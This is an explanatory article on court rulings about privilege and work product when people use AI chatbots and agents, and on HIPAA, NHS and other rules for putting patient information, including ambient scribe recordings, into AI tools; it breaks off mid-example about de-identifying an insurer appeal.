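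Patti added that ChatGPT and similar programs are "tools, not persons", even though people may be running them. This point is the weakest part of the reasoning, since a user might worry about the people running the program. The ruling holds without it, because OpenAI's staff were not Warner's opponents and nothing suggested that they would pass her chats to Gilbarco.

In *Morgan v. V2X, Inc.* (2026), Magistrate Judge Maritza Dominguez Braswell examined privacy more closely. Archie Morgan, who also had no lawyer, was suing his former employer in Colorado for discrimination, and the company wanted to know which AI tool he was using. The judge held that the federal rule for civil cases protects a party's own preparation as well as a lawyer's. She then considered whether using AI waives that protection.

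She reasoned that nearly all electronic communication passes through some company's systems, and that people with Gmail accounts haven't given up all their privacy. The case for privacy is arguably stronger with chatbots, because they are designed to get people to confide in them. She also thought an opponent was highly unlikely to get the text "absent some legal process to compel it". That exception is large, because in January 2026 a judge had upheld an order for OpenAI to give its opponents 20 million chats, though with identifying details removed.

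Morgan still had to name the tool. He hadn't shown how the name would reveal his strategy, and V2X had a good reason to ask, since he appeared to have given the tool some of the company's confidential documents.

In June, the Texas Business Court took the same side in *Tate Group Automotive v. Legacy Automotive Capital*. Judge Grant Dorfman privately reviewed a company executive's ChatGPT conversations about the case and found that several of the logs were work product, but ordered the company to hand over some other pages. The law firm Foley & Lardner reports that he agreed with *Warner* and *Morgan* on waiver and expressly rejected the reasoning in *Heppner*. The firm also incorrectly describes *Heppner* as finding that sharing with AI waives work product protection. The Texas Lawbook notes that the ruling is a non-final minute entry, a short note in the court's record, so it doesn't settle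 the question even in that court.

The next day, in *Assini v Hayward*, Justice Rhonda Fischer (2026) quashed a subpoena to OpenAI itself. The plaintiffs in this New York business dispute wanted the prompts, uploads and answers that John Recchio, a defendant without a lawyer, had used for his court filings and messages. They also wanted any chats that mentioned them, their company or the lawsuit. Fischer found the reasoning in *Morgan* persuasive, but she warned Recchio that his use of AI was frustrating the litigation.

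*Assini* may be the most useful of the four to ordinary users, because it concerns the provider's copy, which they can't control. But Fischer gave little reasoning of her own, and New York's protection is conditional. An opponent can still get material prepared for litigation by showing that they have a substantial need for it and can't get the equivalent elsewhere without undue hardship.

### Two tests for waiver

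A court could find that the same prompt waived privilege but not work product protection, because the two rules have different purposes.

Privilege encourages clients to speak freely to their lawyers in confidence. If a client voluntarily tells an outsider the same thing, it is no longer confidential, so disclosure to almost any third party generally waives the privilege. Work product protection stops one side from taking advantage of the other side's preparation, and disclosure defeats that purpose only if the material goes to the opponent or to someone likely to let the opponent see it. Patti quoted a 1980 appeals court decision that drew this distinction.

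A client who shows a friend their lawyer's memo on the weaknesses of their case has probably waived privilege in the memo. But the memo is still work product, so the other side normally can't demand it unless the friend was likely to pass it on. If the client pastes the memo into a consumer chatbot instead, a judge who regards the provider as an outsider could likewise find that the client waived privilege but that the memo is still protected as work product.

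This puts lawyers who don't litigate at greater risk, because work product protection covers only material prepared for a lawsuit or in anticipation of one. A lawyer negotiating a merger or drafting a will usually has only privilege to rely on, so the stricter test applies.

### Where the courts do disagree

The different tests are only part of the explanation, because judges also disagree about whether someone who has a lawyer can create work product without the lawyer's involvement. *Warner*, *Morgan* and *Assini* don't conflict with *Heppner* on their facts, because the users in those three cases had no lawyers and had to prepare their cases themselves.

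Nixon Peabody's *Lessons from Shealy v. Seaside* (2026) describes a Massachusetts case that is closer to *Heppner*. During a dispute over the sale of a Boston gas station, Earl Wade Shealy Jr. received a letter from the other side alleging default and forwarded it to his romantic partner. She uploaded documents to ChatGPT, generated a reply and other documents, and emailed them back to him. She testified that she was "like a Xerox". On June 16, 2026, Judge Squires-Lee ordered the chats and documents produced. The partner was not Shealy's representative in the case, and nobody had acted at his lawyers' direction. The judge distinguished *Warner* and *Morgan* because Shealy had "sophisticated, capable counsel".

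Squires-Lee also wrote that "AI is a tool, not a person", and that ChatGPT's output therefore could not reveal a lawyer's thinking. Patti had used nearly the same words to support protecting a user's chats, so calling AI a tool doesn't seem to decide much by itself.

*Shealy* doesn't settle what would have happened if Shealy had typed the prompts himself, though Nixon Peabody reads the opinion as suggesting he might have lost too. *Tate* suggests the opposite. The executive in *Tate* was probably working for a company that had a lawyer, since companies normally have to appear in court through one. Unless that lawyer had told the executive to use ChatGPT, the ruling is hard to reconcile with *Heppner*.

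This dispute predates chatbots. In 2021, a magistrate judge in Rakoff's district held that a party's communications could be work product even if no lawyer had directed them. Rakoff, who thought the doctrine existed to protect lawyers' thinking, declined to follow that ruling. Dominguez Braswell pointed out that the federal civil rule covers material prepared "by or for" a party, and that its drafters revised it in 1970 to extend protection beyond lawyers' work. Her reading seems better for civil cases, but Heppner's case was criminal, so that rule didn't apply.

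| Case | Who used the AI tool | Was there a lawyer? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Heppner*, federal court in New York | Criminal defendant | Yes | Not privileged; not work product |
| *Warner*, federal court in Michigan | Plaintiff | No | Work product; not waived |
| *Morgan*, federal court in Colorado | Plaintiff | No | Work product; not automatically waived; plaintiff must name the tool |
| *Tate*, Texas Business Court | Company executive | Probably | Several logs are work product; not waived |
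| *Assini*, New York state court | Defendant | No | Subpoena to OpenAI quashed |
| *Shealy*, Massachusetts state court | Plaintiff's partner | Yes | Not work product |

The judges also directly disagree about whether users of a consumer chatbot can reasonably expect confidentiality. Rakoff concluded from the privacy policy that they can't. Dominguez Braswell accepted that the companies collect data and train on it, but found it "entirely reasonable" to expect some privacy, given how the tools work. She was writing about work product, where that expectation matters less. If another judge applied her view to privilege, a client who used ChatGPT to prepare questions for a lawyer would have a much better chance of keeping the chat private.

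Commentators have taken up the same dispute. Bridget McCormack, a former chief justice of Michigan, and Shlomo Klapper, who founded a company that makes AI for courts, criticized *Heppner* in April in "The Machine Isn't the Interlocutor". The NDNY Federal Court Bar Association's *Gen AI Functions as an Interlocutor* defends the ruling against their criticism. Both titles are right in a sense. A chatbot answers like a person in conversation, unlike a word processor, but it has no interest in the secret and can't decide to tell anyone. The people who could disclose the text work for the provider, as with email.

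Curl and Kshirsagar (2026), in *AI and Privilege After United States v. Heppner*, conclude that under Rakoff's decision a defendant who used an AI translator would not keep the privilege. This is a good test of the ruling because a client who speaks only Spanish may be unable to write to an English-speaking lawyer without a translation tool, and the text reaches the provider before it reaches the lawyer. Rakoff didn't discuss translation, and a court could distinguish it because the client wants to communicate with the lawyer, not get advice from the machine. But his footnote on waiver, read literally, makes no such distinction.

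### When the lawyer types the prompt

A lawyer who uses AI to prepare for trial is in a stronger position than Heppner was. The lawyer's prompts and notes would qualify as work product even under Rakoff's narrow view, because a lawyer prepared them for litigation. By the test in *Warner* and *Morgan*, sending them to an AI company would not normally waive the protection.

Privilege is less certain. Because the lawyer chose to use the tool, the lawyer can argue that the provider is an agent, like the accountant in *Kovel*. A business contract that requires confidentiality strengthens this argument. But Rakoff treated the AI company as an ordinary third party in his footnote, and he described privilege as depending on a human relationship. None of these rulings decides whether a lawyer's use of a business account waives a client's privilege. They also don't decide whether a lawyer who uploads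 a letter without permission can waive the privilege at all, since it belongs to the client.

Nixon Peabody advises clients to involve a lawyer before using AI on a dispute, and to prefer tools used under the lawyer's direction or business platforms with suitable protections. The advice is sensible, though a law firm has an interest in telling people to consult a lawyer first.

A party may also have to disclose prompts to the other side because they helped produce evidence. Minerva26's *The AI Prompts Your Expert Created Just Became Required Disclosures* (2026) reports a federal ruling about an expert witness whose team had used AI prompts to choose which documents she reviewed. The judge held that the prompts were part of the basis for her opinions, and federal rules require a party to disclose that basis. Nobody had kept a complete record of the prompts. Lawyers who want an AI tool to store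 as little as possible therefore have a conflicting obligation to keep the prompts when an expert's team uses one, because the other side may be entitled to see them.

### The Upper Tribunal on "open source" tools

In *UK v Secretary of State for the Home Department* (2026), the United Kingdom's Upper Tribunal dealt with a professional who had put client material into ChatGPT. The decision joined two immigration cases in which lawyers had cited authorities that didn't exist. People usually call it *Munir*, after the applicant in the second case, but the remarks about confidentiality come from the first.

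Tahir Mohammed, a solicitor and immigration adviser, cited a fictitious case in an appeal. When questioned about his use of AI, he said he had also pasted draft emails to clients into ChatGPT to improve them and uploaded Home Office decision letters for it to summarize. He told the tribunal that he now realized this was a data breach.

The three judges said that putting such letters into "an open source AI tool, such as ChatGPT" places the information "on the internet in the public domain", which in their view breaches confidentiality and waives privilege. They said "closed source" tools such as Microsoft Copilot could do tasks such as summarizing without these risks. They repeated the warning about ChatGPT in their general conclusions.

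The tribunal didn't need these comments to reach its decision. The hearing was about whether to refer the lawyers to their regulators for false citations, and Mohammed had already reported himself. Nobody was trying to obtain the letters, and the judgment records no argument about privilege. The law firm DAC Beachcroft calls the comments "broader observations" and notes that no English court or tribunal had previously addressed the issue directly. Whittaker's *AI and privilege* more cautiously describes them as comments on how using AI "could" result in a loss of confidentiality. A later court may well take the warning seriously, but it wouldn't have to follow it as a ruling on privilege.

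The tribunal also misuses the term "open source". Software is open source if anyone may inspect, use and change its code, and ChatGPT is a commercial service whose code OpenAI doesn't release. Open-source software can also keep text confidential. A law firm can download an open-source model and run it on a computer in its own office, which is one of the safest ways to use AI because no provider receives the text. Under the tribunal's wording, this firm would appear to be using the unsafe kind of tool.

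The judges seem to have meant a tool that is open to the public rather than one that keeps a customer's data separate. That distinction is more useful, but it doesn't distinguish ChatGPT from Copilot, because both come in consumer and business versions with different terms. Microsoft has also used OpenAI's models in Copilot. A firm with a business version of ChatGPT might read the judgment, switch to a free version of Copilot and end up with less protection.

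"Public domain" is also wrong, at least as a description of ordinary use. OpenAI stores consumers' chats, but a stranger can't normally find them on the internet, whereas Translate.com did put its users' letters there. The difference matters because in England a client can usually share a privileged document with an outsider in confidence without losing the privilege against everyone else. If OpenAI had published the letters given to ChatGPT, the argument for keeping privilege would fail. If OpenAI only stored them, a court would have to look at what the company had promised to do with them, and the tribunal didn't discuss OpenAI's terms.

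The tribunal also treated Home Office decision letters and Mohammed's emails to his clients alike. A decision letter may contain very sensitive facts about an asylum seeker, and the adviser must keep it confidential. But the Home Office is the other side, so it is hard to see how a letter it wrote could be privileged. Mohammed's emails explaining the decisions have a much stronger claim to privilege.

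The warning's terms are wrong, but lawyers would still be unwise to ignore it. Putting a client's papers into a consumer account without permission may well breach the duty of confidentiality, even though nobody has published anything. Legal Futures' *Solicitor faces probe after putting client documents into ChatGPT* reports that the tribunal expects lawyers who do this to tell their regulator.

### Protective orders

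Most American rulings so far concern a person's own thoughts about a case. Before trial, however, each side may also have to give the other confidential material, such as internal emails, personnel records or sales figures. A court often issues a protective order that limits what the recipient may do with this material, and the judge can decide in that order which AI tools count as outsiders.

In *Morgan*, the existing order arguably covered AI already, but both sides wanted it to be clearer. V2X proposed detailed restrictions that, in the judge's view, appeared to fit its own contracts with AI providers. Morgan proposed requiring a "secure, closed-circuit environment", which she thought dealt with hackers better than with what the provider itself might do. She wrote her own clause instead. Nobody may put confidential information into an AI tool unless the contract with the provider:

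- prohibits it from storing or using what users enter to train or improve its model;
- prohibits it from disclosing the text to others, except where this is essential to delivering the service, and then only to companies under equally strict obligations;
- lets the user have all the confidential information deleted on request.

The user must also keep written proof of these terms.

This is a much better test than "open" or "closed", because a lawyer can check it against a contract. Some of it is still unclear. The first condition could mean that the provider must not store the text for training, or that it must not store the text at all. Under the second reading, a business account with a 30-day log would fail. The last condition could exclude providers that reserve the right to keep flagged text after a customer deletes it.

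Dominguez Braswell recognized that her clause would rule out most, if not all, free or cheap mainstream tools, and that people without lawyers would suffer most. Morgan could still use AI for anything that didn't involve V2X's confidential information. Dominguez Braswell also warned both sides against marking too many documents confidential.

People may take risks with their own secrets that they may not take with someone else's. That could explain why the judge found it reasonable to expect privacy from a chatbot but still banned ordinary chatbots for V2X's documents. A lawyer who holds a client's file is in much the same position as Morgan, who held V2X's documents, so the clause with the ban is probably a better guide for lawyers than the judge's remarks about privacy.

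Sidley's *Generative AI in Discovery* discusses *Morgan* alongside *Jeffries v. Harcros*, another early case on AI clauses in protective orders. In *Tate*, too, the executive's success on work product left open whether uploading the other side's documents to ChatGPT had broken the protective order. Minerva26's *Your Protective Order Wasn't Written for ChatGPT* (2026) explains that the judge ordered the executive to identify every such document. A person can therefore keep a chat private and still face sanctions for what they put in it.

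### An agent with access to local files

In *Airbnb v. Tillman*, a federal court in Kansas considered whether someone can submit a file to an AI tool without uploading it. *Kansas court says an AI agent's folder access was submission* (Robinson, 2026) describes the order, which Magistrate Judge Jennifer Wieland issued on December 2, 2026.

Alan Tillman was defending himself without a lawyer against a trademark claim by Airbnb. The protective order allowed him to submit Airbnb's confidential documents to an AI tool only if he first certified in writing that he could delete them from the tool, that no unauthorized person would have access, and that the environment was secure. Airbnb then gave him material including marketing data, settlement agreements and an expert's report. In April it reminded him of the procedure to follow before "uploading" anything, and he promised to comply.

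Tillman kept the documents on his own hard drive, in a folder he had let Codex, OpenAI's agent, open when it worked on the case. He never gave Airbnb the certificate. In July he told Airbnb's lawyers, "Nothing has been uploaded," although he conceded that AI had examined the expert's report.

At a conference in September, Wieland said that she could not, "under any read of the English language", accept that giving Codex access to the documents was not submitting them. In December, she found that Tillman had violated the order. She permanently barred him from using AI on Airbnb's confidential material and ordered him to move it out of reach of his AI tools and to pay Airbnb's reasonable expenses for briefing the sanctions motion. She refused to ban AI from the whole case or to strike the filings he had written with it.

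The ruling makes technical sense because an agent can send what it reads to the provider's model even if the file stays on the hard drive. Tillman's distinction between uploading a document and letting an agent read it is about who starts the transfer, and has little to do with whether the provider receives the text.

The case would be harder if an agent could open a folder but never did. Wieland's remark in September suggests that access alone would be enough, but she didn't need to decide that because Tillman's agent had reviewed Airbnb's documents. Until a court decides the point, a law firm that connects an agent to its files should keep documents covered by a protective order where the agent can't open them. Tillman or Airbnb may also ask the district judge to reconsider Wieland's order, so it could still change.

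Tillman's explanation of what he could certify may matter more to lawyers than the argument over "submit". He told Airbnb that he could delete the folder and the agent's output from his own computer, but could not vouch for how OpenAI's own storage and backups worked. He said he had used a ChatGPT account at the Business level or above throughout the case, so paying for a better account had not solved this problem. A lawyer with a negotiated contract could certify what the provider had promised to delete, but could not inspect the backups either.

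## When may a physician put patient information into an AI tool?

American physicians may generally put patient information into an AI tool if the company that provides it has signed a business associate agreement with their practice or hospital. HIPAA, the federal health privacy law, doesn't require them to ask the patient first. State law sometimes does, especially if the tool records the patient's voice. Most of the recent lawsuits are about recording. In England, clinicians may use a recording tool without asking for explicit consent, but they must tell the patient and may not use it if the patient refuses.

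### HIPAA and business associates

Whether HIPAA protects medical information depends on who holds it. The law binds "covered entities", which the US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) defines as health plans, clearinghouses (companies that convert billing data between formats) and health care providers that carry out certain standard transactions electronically. Any practice that sends insurers electronic claims is covered. A therapist who takes only cash may not be, but still owes patients an ethical duty of confidentiality and must obey state law.

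Protected health information relates to a person's health, care or payment for care and identifies the person or reasonably could. According to HHS, a phone number in a phone book isn't protected, but a record that a named person was treated at a certain clinic is. A physician who asks a chatbot to write Ana Ruiz a reminder about her appointment at the cancer clinic has therefore entered protected information, even without mentioning a diagnosis.

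An outside company becomes a business associate when it handles this information on a covered entity's behalf. HHS applied the definition to cloud services in October 2016. According to Mintz's *HHS Publishes Guidance on HIPAA and Cloud Computing* (2016), the test is whether the covered entity engages the company to "create, receive, maintain, or transmit" electronic patient information. A company that stores only encrypted files and has no key still qualifies, so an AI provider, which has to decrypt the text to process it, can hardly claim to be exempt. Subcontractors qualify too, so a company that sells note-taking software and sends the transcripts to another company's model also needs an agreement with that other company.

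The agreement must cover several matters, some of which the law firm Hunton lists in its summary of the 2016 guidance:

- which uses and disclosures of the information the company may and must make;
- how it will safeguard the information, including by following HIPAA's Security Rule;
- its duty to report breaches and other security incidents to the practice;
- the same restrictions for its subcontractors;
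- return or destruction of the information when the agreement ends, if feasible.

Password Protected's *Cloud Hosts Are Business Associates Under HIPAA Security Rule* (2016) adds that the provider's ordinary service agreement has to be consistent with these requirements. A practice should therefore read both the service agreement and the business associate agreement. If the first lets the provider keep flagged text for two years and the second requires it to destroy everything when the contract ends, someone needs to settle which one applies before any patient information goes into the tool.

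A consumer chatbot account usually comes without a business associate agreement, because the user has only accepted the consumer terms. A physician who pastes a patient's chart into such an account discloses the information without the contract HIPAA requires. Turning off training on the conversations doesn't replace that agreement. A business account is not enough by itself either, because the practice still has to get the AI company to sign the agreement.

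Health Data Management's *New guidance lays out HIPAA obligations for cloud computing* quotes the 2016 HHS guidance as saying that a cloud provider that meets the definition of a business associate must comply with HIPAA "regardless of whether it has executed a BAA" (business associate agreement). Taken literally, this means a physician could turn a chatbot company into a business associate by pasting in a chart. But a provider that had no reason to know about the patient information has a defense if it fixes the problem within 30 days of finding out, so this does little for the patient.

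Oregon Health & Science University reached a $2.7 million settlement with HHS after storing information about more than 3,000 people on a cloud server without a business associate agreement. The university had also reported breaches involving unencrypted laptops, so the amount doesn't reflect the missing agreement alone.

The ABA's 2008 opinion on outsourcing required law firms to get the client's consent when they couldn't supervise the outside helper. HIPAA relies instead on a contract with the outside company. This is much more practical for a hospital with half a million patients, but it means a patient may never learn which companies have their records.

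### Two legal routes to de-identification

HIPAA does not apply to information that no longer identifies anyone, so a physician can put properly de-identified text into any chatbot without violating HIPAA. HHS accepts two methods of de-identification.

The first, called Safe Harbor, requires the removal of 18 kinds of identifier. They cover the patient's relatives, employers and household members as well as the patient:

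- names;
- places smaller than a state, except the first three digits of a ZIP code if the area they cover has more than 20,000 people;
- dates connected with the person, apart from the year, and exact ages over 89;
- telephone numbers, fax numbers and email addresses;
- Social Security, medical record, health plan, account, and certificate or license numbers;
- vehicle and device identifiers;
- web addresses and IP addresses;
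- fingerprints, voice prints and other biometric identifiers;
- full-face photographs and similar images;
- any other unique identifying number, characteristic or code.

Removing everything on the list is not enough if the physician actually knows that what remains could identify the patient. A note about a state governor's broken hip would fail this test even without a name.

The second method is expert determination. Someone with suitable statistical knowledge analyzes the data, concludes that the risk of an expected recipient identifying anyone is "very small", and documents how they reached that conclusion. The expert can leave in details that Safe Harbor forbids, such as admission dates, if the overall risk stays low enough. This makes sense for a hospital releasing 50,000 records to researchers. Hiring a statistician for one letter is impractical, so a physician using a chatbot in practice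 has to remove the identifiers on Safe Harbor's list.

HHS acknowledges that both de-identification methods leave a very small but "not zero" risk. Studies of re-identification give reasons to doubt that the risk is very small, at least for long free text.

De-identification also gives AI companies a way to use patient information for their own purposes, such as training a model. A business associate may de-identify the information if its agreement authorizes this, and HIPAA doesn't restrict what anyone does with the result. A hospital that wants to prevent this should check the agreement for a de-identification clause, because a ban on training with "protected health information" would not cover de-identified data. Recordings are harder to de-identify than transcripts because they contain the patient's voice, and voice prints are on HIPAA's list of identifiers.

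### What medical bodies add to the law

The American Medical Association's Code of Medical Ethics resembles HIPAA in many respects. Under the Code, physicians may share information with other health care personnel for treatment or health care operations without specific consent, but should share no more than necessary. They should also notify the patient of a disclosure when feasible, which goes further than HIPAA. It is unclear whether an AI company counts as "health care personnel". If it doesn't, the Code's general rule applies, and patients are entitled to decide who receives their information.

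The World Medical Association's International Code of Medical Ethics, revised in 2022, is stricter on its face. It allows disclosure only with the patient's voluntary informed consent or, in exceptional cases, to meet an overriding ethical obligation. Read literally, this would stop a physician from sending a blood sample to an outside laboratory without the patient's informed consent, so the code presumably allows physicians to share information with those who ordinarily help them provide care. It is unclear from the code whether that includes AI companies.

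In the UK, the General Medical Council lets doctors rely on implied consent when they share information for a patient's own care. The patient must have had ready access to an explanation of how the information is used and of the right to object, and must not have objected. The recipient must also understand that the information is confidential. These conditions largely restate the English law of confidence, but a doctor can apply them to an AI tool one by one.

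Australia's practitioner regulator, Ahpra, asks the most of practitioners. Its 2024 guidance on AI says that existing professional codes already apply. It also asks practitioners to involve patients in the decision to use any tool that needs their personal data, obtain informed consent and ideally note it in the record. Recordings need special care because recording a private conversation without consent may be a crime. Unlike HIPAA, the guidance makes the patient's agreement part of proper use, even if the contract with the vendor is perfect.

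### What an ambient scribe records

An ambient scribe is an AI tool that records a consultation and drafts the clinical note. The physician usually starts it on a phone or tablet. The tool sends the audio to the vendor's servers, where software transcribes it and a model writes a draft. The physician corrects the draft and adds it to the patient's record. By then there may be four versions of the visit: the recording, the transcript, the draft and the final note.

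The recording contains far more than the note. A physician might write "discussed alcohol use", while the recording includes the patient's account of last weekend and the patient's spouse disagreeing with it. NHS England tells clinicians to consider removing what a patient said about other people before saving the note, but by then the vendor has already received those remarks.

Confidentiality matters even more in mental health care. Kaiser Permanente, an American health system, announced in 2024 that it was introducing an AI scribe made by Abridge, including for mental health clinicians. The Markup's *Your medical provider might be recording your mental health care visits* (2026) reports that the growing use of such tools worries both patients and practitioners. Therapists may deliberately keep their notes brief to protect the patient, and a full recording defeats that purpose for as long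 as it exists.

### NHS England's rules for scribes

The most detailed public rules are in NHS England's *Using AI-enabled ambient scribing products in health and care settings*, published in March 2026. Digital Health's *NHSE publishes fresh guidance on safe use of ambient scribes* (2026) reports that the privacy regulator and the National Data Guardian, who speaks for patients on the use of their data, contributed to the guidance. A hospital that follows it therefore has some reason to expect the regulator to agree with how the hospital uses these tools.

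Clinicians don't need explicit consent to use an AI scribe for a patient's own care. But they can't assume that patients know about the technology, so they must mention it at the start of the session. A patient who then doesn't object has given implied consent. NHS England expects this requirement to change, and thinks clinicians may no longer need to tell patients who are already familiar with scribes every time.

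A patient can refuse the use of an AI tool under either common law or data protection law. Under the common law duty of confidentiality, a refusal is final and the clinician cannot use the tool. Under the UK GDPR, a patient can object to the processing of personal data, but an organization may override the objection if it has compelling legitimate grounds. The common law rule therefore decides whether the tool can be used in the consulting room. The data protection right is more useful afterwards, if a patient wants the organization to stop storing a recording.

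The guidance also requires or recommends that organizations:

- approve the product before staff use it;
- carry out a data protection impact assessment, which is very likely a legal requirement;
- give the vendor clear instructions on storage and deletion;
- make sure the vendor doesn't use patient data for anything beyond the patient's care;
- have the clinician check every note before it enters the record;
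- be able to give patients copies of recordings and transcripts that still exist.

The guidance allows organizations to delete the recording and transcript once a clinician has approved the summary, unless they need them longer to check the tool's safety and accuracy. However, its sample script for patients states that the recording "will be deleted" at that point. A hospital that keeps some recordings for quality checks needs to change the script to avoid making a false promise at the start of each appointment.

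Clinicians in England are also told to explain how refusing might affect the patient's care, for example because the doctor will have less time to talk. The *Ambient Listening AI Scribe Consent Guide* (2026) from CTRC, California's telehealth resource center, offers nearly the opposite script, in which the clinician asks for permission outright and promises that a refusal "will not affect your care today". The English version may be more honest, since typing does take time. But patients may not feel very free to refuse if they are told it means less of the doctor's attention. The Californian script also produces a clear yes or no, which the clinician notes in the chart.

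NHS England's *Guidance on the use of AI-enabled ambient scribing products* is for organizations that buy these tools. It refers them to a national registry of suppliers, but suppliers certify themselves, and NHS England checks only that their submissions are complete and doesn't endorse any of them. Being on the registry is therefore weak evidence that a supplier protects recordings, and the hospital still has to do its own checks. Pilots may last up to four months and have to meet the same requirements.

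That document also said that scribes that summarize would probably count as medical devices and so come under another regulator. In July, NHS England's *Medical device regulation for ambient voice technology products* (2026) announced a more relaxed position, under which some products that only transcribe, summarize, draft letters or suggest codes for a clinician to review are not medical devices, while those intended to support diagnosis or treatment are. This changes little about confidentiality, since medical device rules are mainly about safety. In the same letter, NHS England tells hospital boards to consider privacy and consent, and to secure contractual rights to audit the vendor and to respond when the vendor changes the AI model.

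### Lawsuits over recording without consent

HIPAA Journal explains that HIPAA doesn't require a patient's consent for an AI scribe if the hospital has a business associate agreement with the vendor, because taking notes is part of running a health care service. Patients have therefore sued under other laws. California requires everyone in a confidential conversation to agree before anyone records it, and the hospital's contract with the vendor doesn't replace the patient's consent.

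*Saucedo v. Sharp HealthCare* was the first of the California cases to attract wide attention. Jose Saucedo had an appointment in July 2025 at a clinic belonging to Sharp, a health system in San Diego. According to Becker's Hospital Review's *Patient sues Sharp HealthCare over ambient AI use*, he read his notes and found out that the clinic had recorded the appointment. He sued that November. De Marco (2025) reports in *Lawsuit claims Sharp HealthCare secretly recorded exam room conversations without patient consent* that he also alleges Sharp falsely documented patients' consent. Holland & Knight (2026) lists a second California case, *Stewart v. Kurien*, with similar claims.

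The allegation about false entries, if true, may be the most damaging part of the case. A scribe writes the note, so it could also record that the patient agreed to its use, even if nobody had asked. A busy physician might approve that sentence with the rest of the note. Hospitals that use the Californian script would be wise to have a person enter the consent line.

*Washington v. Sutter Health*, filed in federal court on April 8, 2026, involves two more Californian health systems, Sutter Health and MemorialCare. Potter Handy's *Class Complaint and Demand for Jury Trial* (2026), from the plaintiffs' law firm, alleges that Abridge's software recorded entire visits and sent the audio to outside servers. The three patients say they got no "clear notice" of this, so there could still be a dispute about posters and forms they may have seen. The complaint is much vaguer about what happened to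 the recordings next. It alleges "upon information and belief" that Abridge's systems keep or process them, and that people may have access to them for purposes such as troubleshooting and improving the model. The plaintiffs evidently don't know, and a patient can't easily find out before suing.

Lawyers are interested in these cases because the potential damages are large. California's recording law allows $5,000 per violation, or three times the actual damages if that is more. At $5,000 each, 10,000 recorded visits would come to $50 million. The state's medical confidentiality law allows $1,000 for a negligent release even if the patient suffered no harm. The law firm Alston & Bird compares these cases to earlier ones over tracking code on hospital websites, in which plaintiffs used the same statutes to get settlements. It warns that HIPAA "is not a complete shield". The Sutter plaintiffs'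 claim under the federal Wiretap Act looks weaker, because federal law generally lets people record conversations they take part in, and the physicians were part of these.

The Ohio case depends largely on what happened to the recordings, because Ohio also generally lets one participant record a conversation. Van Alstin's *Children's hospital sued for allegedly sharing patient conversations to train AI model* describes a parent's claim that Dayton Children's Hospital let Abridge use recordings to improve its products without proper consent. The parent, whose two children received care there, including mental health services, says nobody mentioned the scribe. The hospital strongly disputes the allegations and says it uses secure, HIPAA-compliant technology. Compliance may not answer the complaint, however, because a HIPAA-compliant agreement can allow the vendor to de-identify recordings and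 then use the resulting data.

| Case | Main issue | Status |
|---|---|---|
| *Saucedo v. Sharp HealthCare*, California | Recording without consent; false consent entries | Filed November 2025 as a proposed class action |
| *Stewart v. Kurien*, California | The same | On Holland & Knight's list in May 2026 |
| *Washington v. Sutter Health*, federal court in California | Recording and transmission without informed consent | Filed April 2026 as a proposed class action |
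| Suit involving Allegheny Health Network, Pennsylvania | State wiretapping law | Recently filed as of November 2026 |
| Dayton Children's Hospital, federal court in Ohio | Use of recordings to improve the vendor's products | Reported November 2026; the hospital disputes it |
| *Raphael v. Mantei*, Washington State | A patient's right to a copy of the recording | Trial court ruled against the patient, August 2026 |

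*Wiretapping class action targets AI in the doctor's office* (O'Brien, 2026) reports on the Pennsylvania suit, which also involves Abridge. No court appears to have decided yet whether a hospital broke the law by using an AI scribe without asking patients. Ontario's privacy commissioner has treated one recording as a breach, but the hospital in that case had never approved the software.

### Can a patient get the recording?

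*Patients don’t have right to ambient AI recordings, court says*, an article by Henry on the American Medical Association's website, describes the August 7 ruling in *Raphael v. Mantei*. In the spring of 2026, Gail Raphael had a video appointment with a physician at The Vancouver Clinic in Washington State. They discussed the physician's failed attempts to find her a rheumatologist, and at the end the physician said she would no longer be Raphael's doctor. Raphael knew about the recording of the appointment and wanted a copy.

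Washington law gives patients access to their recorded health information, except information used solely for administrative purposes. The clinic used its scribe's recording to help write the note, and the judge held that this was an administrative purpose. In a brief supporting the clinic, the AMA had compared such recordings to dictation and handwritten notes, and argued that only the physician's final note reflects professional judgment.

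The comparison with dictation is not very convincing, because dictation contains what the physician says after the visit, while this recording also contained the patient's words. A patient who disputes the note may want the recording because the physician's judgment hasn't shaped it. The AMA's argument about time is better, because if patients could demand every recording, clinics would have to keep and organize audio they would otherwise delete.

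The ruling comes from a trial court and interprets only one state's law. In England, a patient in Raphael's position could probably get the recording if it still existed. NHS England tells organizations that the right of access covers audio and transcripts, and that they must pause deletion when a request arrives.

### Health chatbots for patients and for clinicians

In January 2026, OpenAI launched two products with confusingly similar names. ChatGPT Health is for patients, who can connect their medical records and fitness apps and ask about their test results. ChatGPT for Healthcare is for hospitals and their staff, and OpenAI offers a business associate agreement with it. In the same month, Anthropic announced Claude for Healthcare, which is aimed at providers and insurers, and also let paying American consumers connect their health records to Claude.

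| | Tools for patients | Tools for clinicians |
|---|---|---|
| Who enters the information | The patient | The physician or other staff |
| Whom the company works for | The patient | The hospital or practice |
| Contract | Consumer terms, perhaps with extra promises about health data | Business contract with a business associate agreement |
| Does HIPAA bind the company? | Usually not | Yes |

HIPAA usually doesn't apply to the patient versions of these tools because the company isn't acting for a covered entity. If a patient downloads a hospital record and uploads it to a chatbot, HIPAA still protects the hospital's copy but not the one uploaded. When OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, it promised not to train its main models on conversations there, but that promise appears only in the company's own terms. If a hospital offers patients a chatbot, the vendor is working for the hospital and needs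 a business associate agreement.

Patients may do what they like with their own records, so a physician breaks no rule when a patient uploads a scan report. If a physician uses the patient version of an AI tool for work, the same rules apply as for any other consumer account, even if the product looks medical. Physicians who recommend a patient version to patients should probably mention that the hospital's privacy rules don't cover it.

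### An appeal letter to an insurer

Suppose a rheumatologist in Columbus, Ohio, has a patient named Maria Lopez, a 46-year-old teacher. Her insurer has refused to pay for a drug because she hasn't tried a cheaper one. Her chart shows that she took the cheaper one for five months and stopped because it affected her liver. It also has several pages about depression and her divorce. The rheumatologist wants an AI tool to read the chart and draft an appeal.

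Because the purpose is payment, HIPAA lets the physician send information to the insurer without Lopez's written authorization, but only as much as the appeal needs. The depression and the divorce have nothing to do with her liver and should stay out of the letter.

The easiest option is to use a tool that the hospital has approved and that comes with a business associate agreement. The physician can then give it the real chart. HIPAA doesn't require asking Lopez, though the AMA's Code favors telling her, and she is unlikely to object to help getting her drug. The physician should still select only the relevant pages, since neither the vendor nor the insurer needs to read about the divorce. If the tool is an agent connected to the record system, it should have access only to this patient's chart.

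If the physician has only a personal chatbot account, the chart can't go in. The physician could write a short, de-identified summary instead:

| In the chart | In the prompt |
|---|---|
| Maria Lopez, 46 | A 46-year-old patient |
| Teacher at a named school in Columbus | Left out |
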